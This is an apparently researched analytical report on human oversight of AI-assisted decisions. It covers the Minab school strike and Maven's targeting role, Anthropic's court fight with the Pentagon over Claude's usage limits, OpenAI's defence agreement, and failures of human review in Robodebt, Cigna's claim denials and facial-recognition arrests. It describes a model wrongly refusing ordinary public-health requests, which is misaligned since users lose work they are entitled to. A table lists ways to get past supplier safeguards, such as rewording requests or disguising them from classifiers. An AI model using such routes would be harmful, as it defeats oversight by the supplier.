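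US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Staff had prepared target lists before the attack began, so the average of about 86 seconds per target doesn't show how long reviewers had for each. But work on proposed lists took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, people familiar with the Department of Defense's internal inquiry told Bloomberg, as reported in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI helped staff process large amounts of information while humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

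### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the places hit on February 28 was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck it that morning. After the first explosion, frightened children gathered around their teachers, and then the second missile hit, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

Counts of the dead differ. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that 123 children died. A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths in all, and Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults.

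The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons experts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. An American official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By March 11, a military investigation's first findings pointed to the United States and to a probable intelligence error on the target list, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

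Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and a Guard naval base was still next door. US databases still listed the site as military. Satellite images showed that the school had a playground and sports markings, and that walls and separate entrances now divided it from the base. Some of these changes were almost ten years old.

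An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes this as the first failure, because everyone who later relied on the main database started from a wrong label.

Three sources told CNN that the department's software for developing targets also contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). According to Bloomberg's sources, the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. No one from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site, and the department had cut their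 staff.

Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter said the new functions had already found some anomalies.

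The new functions suggest that Maven could have made such a check earlier if someone had asked for it. They don't prove that the old version malfunctioned, since a company can add a check that it never promised.

### What is known of Claude's role

Maven included Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude in the Iran strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

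Neither report establishes that Claude proposed the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. But Maven combines many programs and data sources, and its main database already listed the school as a military facility. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

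David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that a human probably made the final decision. His opinion is not a finding of the inquiry, but it fits Cooper's description of how the command worked. If Petraeus was right, the approval step was in place on February 28 and someone approved an attack on a school.

### The state of the inquiry

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official later attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, according to Egypt Independent. In July, the Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that the Pentagon had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers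 demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

In September the UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, the body behind the mission, as having achieved nothing for human rights. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan summary of another Bloomberg article, says that advisers to the defense secretary told staff the Minab school report would not be published until after November 3 at the earliest. Newsweek reported that the department still hadn't released it by November 26.

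### Separating bad intelligence from reliance on AI

The wrong label on the school came from people and databases, and it existed years before the war. It could have led to the same strike without any AI. Lawfare similarly blames the department's practices rather than the presence of AI, and cites a 2021 US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians after people misidentified the target.

Over-reliance on AI is a separate failure because it affected whether anyone caught the error. Someone who expects Maven to check an old database entry has less reason to look at a recent satellite image, and may not do so. According to the officials, staff left this check to the software in the Minab case. The software's maker says it was never responsible for the check, so in effect nobody was.

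The reports of ignored alerts complicate this explanation. If CNN's sources are right, software warned that intelligence was old and people overrode the warning, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias. Both problems could have occurred, since some staff may have trusted Maven while others ignored the alerts. But ignored alerts need a different remedy, because better warnings wouldn't help officials who had decided they had no time for them.

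Speed made both problems worse. The staff who prepared this target were short of time because the administration had ordered a very large attack on a particular schedule. Surprise may have had real military value on the first day, but a naval base doesn't move, so the strike on this building could have waited until someone looked at a current picture.

The available evidence tentatively suggests that the mistake would not have happened without the outdated record, and that the rushed review, the missing specialists and the misplaced trust in Maven each removed a chance to correct it. No public evidence shows that an AI model chose the school on its own, or that the strike would still have gone ahead if one competent person had spent ten minutes reviewing it.

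### Why approvers seldom refuse

The organisations that employ target reviewers often want more targets. B. described constant pressure from above during the early weeks in Gaza: "Bring us more targets." The pressure also influenced decisions that no one had directly ordered. Another officer decided alone to add about 1,200 people to a tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen, and later thought this had been a serious decision for someone at that level to make.

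Counting targets encourages this because approvals are easy to count and good refusals are not. A commander sees the same day that a unit has approved 300 targets instead of 400, but may never find out that one of the approved targets was a family with no connection to the enemy. Even at Minab, with worldwide attention and missile fragments on the ground, the department had not published an explanation nine months later.

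Rank also makes it harder to refuse a target. By the time a nomination reaches a reviewer, senior officers may have approved the type of target, the number of civilian deaths they will accept and the target list. To refuse, a junior officer has to reopen questions that superiors regard as closed, usually with less information than they had. A reviewer who delays a strike on a real rocket launcher may also share the blame if the launcher fires, whereas one who approves the wrong building can blame the database, the software and the approved procedure.

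Specialists in civilian harm can counter some of this pressure because their job is to find reasons for caution. They map where civilians live and work, assess who is likely to be present and look for less dangerous ways to attack a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has reduced this work while calling for "maximum lethality" and criticising "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. In April, the military added text on reducing civilian harm to its targeting doctrine, but people need time to apply it.

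An organisation that rewards approvals and punishes only delay will get more approvals, including wrong ones, even from people who don't particularly trust the software.

### Second reviewers, minimum times and outside checks

An article in The Cove describes an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's AI model has recommended. The legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. The article suggests several procedures that units could try:

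- The operator states the recommendation, the model's confidence, its name and the source of its data aloud, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike.
- Staff flag any recommendation whose training data is suspect or whose model has recently changed.
- A second officer must approve strikes that carry a high risk to civilians or that rest on an ally's recommendation.
- The legal adviser asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
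- Units keep records of strikes based on AI recommendations and review them afterwards.

The question about independent evidence is probably the most useful. Asking it would not have been enough at Minab if the officer had answered from the main targeting database, because the AI system used the same information. The second officer could fail for the same reason. The proposed rule also sets a maximum delay for the second approval but no minimum time for examining the target.

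A minimum review time would limit how many targets an armed force can approve. The limit is the number of reviewers multiplied by their time on duty, divided by the minimum time. Twenty reviewers who work eight hours each and must spend at least ten minutes on a target can handle 960 targets a day, or 480 if two of them must check each one. A commander who wants 1,000 strikes a day must find more reviewers or accept fewer strikes. Reviewers could still let the ten minutes pass without thinking about the target, but they could no longer claim that they had no time.

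Some targeting experts want more automation instead. NDTV mentions the idea of checking each target against public websites such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This could have helped at Minab, because the school operated openly. It would also use information from outside the military's databases, which another reviewer looking at the same screen could not provide.

The philosopher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, sees a danger in using AI agents built on language models to combine intelligence for lethal attacks. Suppose a drone's camera shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted message about fuel suggests a different number of trucks. An agent could reconcile these reports into one clear picture, and the commander might never learn that they conflicted. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably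 use agents this way under present conditions, but regards a ban as unrealistic. It is unclear how far armed forces have adopted agents for this purpose.

Minab partly supports both views. An agent that searched every system might have found the 2019 note, but one that trusted the main database might have dismissed the note as an error. Software that shows reviewers the conflict without resolving it would meet part of Davidovic's objection, if the reviewers have time to investigate.

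Most of these remedies are policies. A commander can waive the second officer or shorten the minimum time, perhaps in the same order that calls for a faster campaign. Software could enforce the wait by holding each target until two people have examined it, but whoever administers the software could turn that off. According to CNN, the US targeting platform already included alerts about outdated intelligence, and officials could ignore them.

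## Limits set by the companies that supply the AI models

An armed force can drop its own review rules whenever it wants more strikes, but it can't always remove the limits a supplier has placed on an AI model. In 2026 the US Department of Defense fought the AI company Anthropic in two courts over such limits. The department also signed an agreement with a competitor, OpenAI, which described the agreement as more protective than Anthropic's.

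### Four ways to limit a model

The simplest limit is a contract term that forbids certain uses. If the buyer breaks it, the supplier can end the contract or sue, but the model keeps working in the meantime.

The supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so the refusals are copied with them, even onto computers that the supplier can't access. But the model has little information beyond the request itself, so it may refuse a harmless task or carry out a forbidden one that the user has described in innocent terms.

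A classifier is a separate program that checks requests and answers and can flag or block them. A supplier that runs the classifier on its own servers can update it quickly and see what it catches. The supplier can also withhold the model's weights and run the model in a data centre, so that a weapon can use it only through a communications link.

| Limit | How a buyer could get past it | Would the supplier notice? |
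|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Ignore it or negotiate a new one | Only if someone reports the breach |
| Trained refusal | Reword the request, or retrain the model if the buyer has the weights | Probably not, if the model runs on the buyer's computers |
| Supplier's classifier | Disguise the request or persuade the supplier to change the classifier | Yes, if the classifier catches the request |
| Model kept off the weapon | Obtain the weights or link the weapon to the server | Yes, if the buyer asks for the weights; perhaps not, if it adds a link |

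A contract term is a changeable policy. The other three limits are technical constraints controlled by the AI supplier instead of the weapon's owner. A buyer can avoid all four limits by switching to another supplier.

Anthropic had limited control over the US defence department's use of its model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy for Claude Gov, the version for national security users, as "a purely contractual limit". According to the order, Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program couldn't block anything. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new model, which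 the department and its cloud providers would test before using it.

### Anthropic's two refusals

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for defense work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

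That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a new platform, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was therefore partly about the state of the technology. It apparently did not cover recommending targets for a person to approve, since the US military reportedly used Claude for this in Iran.

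Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also helps review new autonomous weapons. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If so, a company executive would have had a part in approving actions during an operation, which any commander would have good reason to oppose. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

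Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an actual operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the department that the company did not object to that use.

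On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

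About an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both gave the military up to six months to switch to other suppliers. On March 3, Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

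### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day of the ban. It published part of the text the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said its technology must not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions. It planned to enforce these limits through contract terms, models with their safety training intact, classifiers under its own control, and cloud-only deployment.

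OpenAI also promised to keep cleared employees "in the loop", meaning engineers who help the government use the models and researchers who help improve them. OpenAI did not claim that these employees would approve strikes.

The contract permits "all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had rejected, but adds restrictions. The department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this restriction applies only where some other rule already requires human control.

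Few US rules clearly require human control. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, a standard a weapon can meet without anyone approving its individual attacks. American diplomats treat judgment and control as different standards. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons the week after the agreement, they explicitly rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

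Read literally, the clause might exclude almost nothing involving conventional weapons. It would apply most clearly to the decision to use nuclear weapons, where the United States has affirmed human control in a joint statement by two presidents. But that statement may not count as a law, a regulation or department policy.

A court might instead read "human control" as shorthand for whatever the directive requires. The clause would then stop the department from using OpenAI's model in a weapon that had not gone through a required senior review, for example. OpenAI would have grounds to end the contract if the department broke its own policy. But the search drone, which looks for tanks by itself, would comply under either reading once the senior officials had approved it.

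The word "independently" is more open to interpretation. If a model chose the targets while an officer watched and could stop the attack, the department could argue that the model was not directing the weapon independently. The contract also requires realistic testing before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. That requirement may only restate the directive, but it would be odd to include it if the contract barred the model from all such weapons.

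OpenAI's list of prohibited uses has none of these qualifications, so its public promise is broader than the published clause. On March 2 the company announced additional terms on surveillance, which did not change the weapons clause. These terms prohibit deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies, and OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

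### Whether a model in the cloud can direct a weapon

OpenAI says its cloud-only deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons", because such weapons need a model on an edge device, meaning a computer in the field. This is right for a drone that has to work after jamming cuts its radio link, and for the last moments of an attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 56 metres in two seconds, so a server that took that long to answer could not steer it into a moving vehicle.

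Choosing which vehicle to attack doesn't need such speed. In the kind of network that Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to classify as an autonomous weapon, a large model could stay in a data centre and pick the target from a drone's pictures, and a small program on the drone could then steer it to the target. The army's own officers might have no part in these attacks, though an enemy could stop further ones by cutting the link between the drone and the data centre.

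A cloud model could also help engineers write the recognition software for a drone that flies without a communications link. The finished software would run on the drone's own computer, and OpenAI's model would play no part in the attack itself. It is doubtful whether this counts as using the model to "direct" a weapon.

OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers to catch these uses. If a user asks the model to rank twelve vehicles by military importance, a classifier can check the request and the answer, but it can't detect whether an officer will study the ranking or a program will send a drone to the first vehicle on it. To find out, OpenAI would need access to the software that receives the answer. The company says its deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, but the published terms don't mention such access.

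OpenAI has leverage because it runs the model and its classifiers and can refuse to serve a request. That leverage is hard to reconcile with the White House memorandum of June 2026, which requires the government to ensure that no company can prevent the use of AI that the armed forces depend on. The department would have to persuade OpenAI to give up some of its control, keep another supplier ready, or decide that it doesn't depend on OpenAI.

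### Whether a new policy would loosen the terms

OpenAI also says that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part. The sentence on testing cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant to fix that standard. The weapons clause has no date and refers to cases where policy "requires" human control, which the department could reasonably read as the policy in force when it uses the system.

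The dates in the surveillance terms don't settle the matter either. "National Security Act of 1947" is the name of a law that Congress has amended many times, and a reference to it would not normally exclude later amendments. Unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer, and OpenAI's public explanation could help its case in a dispute over what the parties intended.

Even if the contract's terms could never change, they would preserve the 2023 directive, which already permits autonomous weapons after a senior review. The contract would keep the directive's requirement for realistic testing even if a later directive dropped it, but it would not give a person the right to approve each attack. But the two parties can amend their contract. If the department breaks the terms, the remedy OpenAI mentions is ending the agreement, which would stop future use of a cloud model but couldn't undo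 an attack.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the department had many other vendors that had "never raised" these concerns and would never hold a veto over it. His statement is evidence that Anthropic was unusual, but it comes from one side of a negotiation and doesn't establish what each vendor signed.

OpenAI wrote that several other leading AI companies generally shared its three limits, but it also accused unnamed competitors of reducing or removing their safeguards for national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. Both statements could be true, since a company can share the limits but protect them only with a contract term. Hegseth's January order requires an "any lawful use" term in the department's AI contracts, so a supplier that signs under that order accepts at least that term. OpenAI said it had asked the department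 to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on almost every claim. The 2010 law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become a potential saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms.

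The department's technical case had largely failed by then. Michael had warned in a March 2 memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin found nothing to support this and noted that the department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

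She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had imposed the penalties without giving the company a chance to respond. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

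Lin's ruling protects a supplier from retaliation for defending its limits on how the military uses AI, but Lin did not hold that a supplier has a right to impose those limits. The department remained free to reject them and choose another company, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25, upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the active military conflict.

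The ruling depended on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers "any person", not only an adversary. The risks it lists are sabotage, malicious acts and the possibility that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that training Claude to refuse tasks manipulates how it works, and that a good motive doesn't matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". RedState notes that by the majority's reasoning the manipulation was certain, not just a risk, because Anthropic openly builds the refusals into its product.

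The majority's practical concern was that if a model may refuse a task, a commander can't be sure that a system built on it will work when needed. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was able and willing to use training to back up its contract terms. The department therefore had grounds to fear that a critical defense system would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

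The concern is legitimate, because a ship's crew under missile attack has no time to work around software that wrongly refuses a lawful order. The majority pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. In the best-documented case, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to Lin, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem and nothing suggested that the agency was dissatisfied. The case shows that the model can wrongly refuse requests, but it is weak evidence about a version adapted for military users.

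The two courts also seem to disagree on a fact. Lin wrote that Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy by technical means, whereas Katsas wrote that it could do so through training. The statements are compatible if Lin meant a model already in use and Katsas meant the next one. Anthropic can't alter a deployed copy of Claude, but it can train a successor to refuse more. The department could find at least some of these refusals in testing and decline to install the new model, although tests may miss refusals that occur only in unusual circumstances.

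Some of the judges' worries apply to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Even a model with no trained refusals can fail without warning. The nuclear locks described earlier may also keep a weapon from working when someone wants to use it, and the government accepts that risk, but it holds the codes itself.

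The ruling could discourage suppliers from using the stronger kinds of limit. Training a refusal into a model counts as manipulation under the majority's reading, and a classifier that blocks a lawful military request might too. OpenAI insists on full control over its safeguards, so it could then face the same designation if the department objected to what they blocked. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A written limit with no technical enforcement wouldn't interfere with the product's function, but it would also do less to prevent a forbidden use.

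The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, and had given it prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision. Henderson objected that Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

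### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

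Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision when the article appeared on November 20. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under the 2010 law, but the one under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts, so contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the department.

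### Who should set the limits

The argument for government control is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026)). Katsas similarly wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. Letting suppliers set the rules also poses a practical problem, because troops may have to work with systems that refuse different things, and a company could change its rules from one model to the next.

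Anthropic agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from understanding how the models behave and where they fail, not from second-guessing its expertise in running operations. Similarly, an aircraft maker can set a maximum speed without claiming command of the air force. This comparison fits the claim that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which could stop being true as the technology improves. It fits surveillance less well, because Anthropic's objection there was also about citizens' rights and would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

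Both sides recognised that the department could choose another supplier. They disagreed about whether a company may openly limit a product the department still wants. Hegseth went further by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which would have taken away the company's freedom to withdraw from the deal.

The democratic argument against suppliers' limits would be stronger if elected legislators had decided how much human approval autonomous weapons need. Congress hasn't done so, and the executive branch can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, since companies answer to investors and can abandon their limits under pressure. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. But without a law, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit that officials can't remove by themselves.

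How long a supplier's limit can constrain the department depends on what competing suppliers offer. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and had an agreement with OpenAI by the end of the first day. If another company offers a comparable model without the limit, a supplier can delay the department by roughly the time it takes to switch. A supplier's refusal can also make a policy change public. In February, the public learned that the department wanted the two restrictions removed, because a company had refused and the dispute became public. The revised targeting doctrine, by contrast, stayed out of public view for about two months.

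## Human review in insurance, welfare, policing, driving and software

Insurers, welfare agencies and software companies also promise that a person checks what a computer proposes. Their checks are easier to study than military ones because courts, public inquiries and the companies' own usage data have shown how they work. Some organisations dropped the check to save money, others kept it only as a signature, and some made it a setting that users can turn off.

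### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used to compare the income that people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch didn't prove that anyone owed money, so a compliance officer would open the file, contact the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, ask the employer for exact figures. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes these details from the royal commission's report.

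The Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, replaced most of that work with software. The software took the income an employer had reported, often for a whole year, and averaged it over the fortnights in that period. If the average was too high for the benefit a person had received, and the person hadn't gone online to disprove it, the system raised a debt. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The software would assume an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 when the student had no work, and could demand some of the benefits back.

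Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not comply, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

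In September 2016 the agency began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as it had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). It also called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

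The old review would have caught the student's case, because an officer who asked the employer for exact figures would have learned that the job ended in June. But human involvement alone would not have been enough. In a manual version of the scheme that the agency ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data if someone didn't reply, so they could have made the same mistake as the software. The scheme did its damage by dropping the request for independent information, a change that also removed most of the staff from the process.

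The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and published algorithms, and a body to audit them. In November 2025, Australia made a new assessment tool mandatory in aged care. Human assessors collected the information and software decided how much support each person qualified for, but the assessors could not override the result, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A Senate inquiry heard that people had filed 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. The Senate then passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported.

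Parliament has also moved in the opposite direction. In August 2026 it passed a disability insurance bill (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026) that, according to iTnews, lets computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion or judgment. Two weeks later the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would generally prohibit automating such judgments, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons for such schemes. Pressure to save on staff is presumably one of those reasons.

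### Cigna's batch denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it as medically unnecessary. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed such rejections without opening the patient's file. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or treatment. Claims that didn't match went to a doctor, who could reject them in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that rejecting 50 at a time took only 10 seconds.

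Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 of them, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Even the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender took almost 17 times as long per decision.

The company's estimates help explain the speed. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. But a denial that went through a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process, according to former executives. Cigna had previously just paid for the test because examining each claim properly would have cost more than the denials saved.

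Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no one was denied care, because the reviews came after treatment. It also called the claim that its doctors rejected cases without examining them "incorrect", but would not give details. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Some of the denials were probably correct, since the list contained real medical criteria, but a doctor who never saw the file couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

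Cigna members sued in California, arguing that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. Several states have since passed laws on automated denials:

- California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make the decision and to consider the patient's own medical history.
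- Texas has prohibited insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make denials, even in part, since September 2025.
- Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment since July 2026.

A law that only required a doctor to make the decision would have changed little, because doctors had signed all of Cigna's denials. The requirements to consider the patient's history and to review each case individually are more useful because a doctor can't meet them without opening the file. But none of these laws sets a minimum review time, and state insurance law generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

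### Arrests on a facial-recognition match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial-recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to his old driving-licence photo. The Michigan State Police report on the match said in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

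The detective sought confirmation from a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. Police showed the contractor a line-up of six photos, including the licence photo, and the contractor picked Williams. The software had chosen that photo because it resembled the man in the video, so it was likely to stand out to anyone who compared the six with the video. The contractor's choice was therefore not independent confirmation, and although two people had now endorsed the match, the evidence was hardly stronger than before. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

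In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had made the same mistake, arresting people identified by facial recognition without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The newspaper had obtained detailed records from 23 departments, and most of them were among the 15. The records don't show how common this is nationally, because many departments don't record when they use the software.

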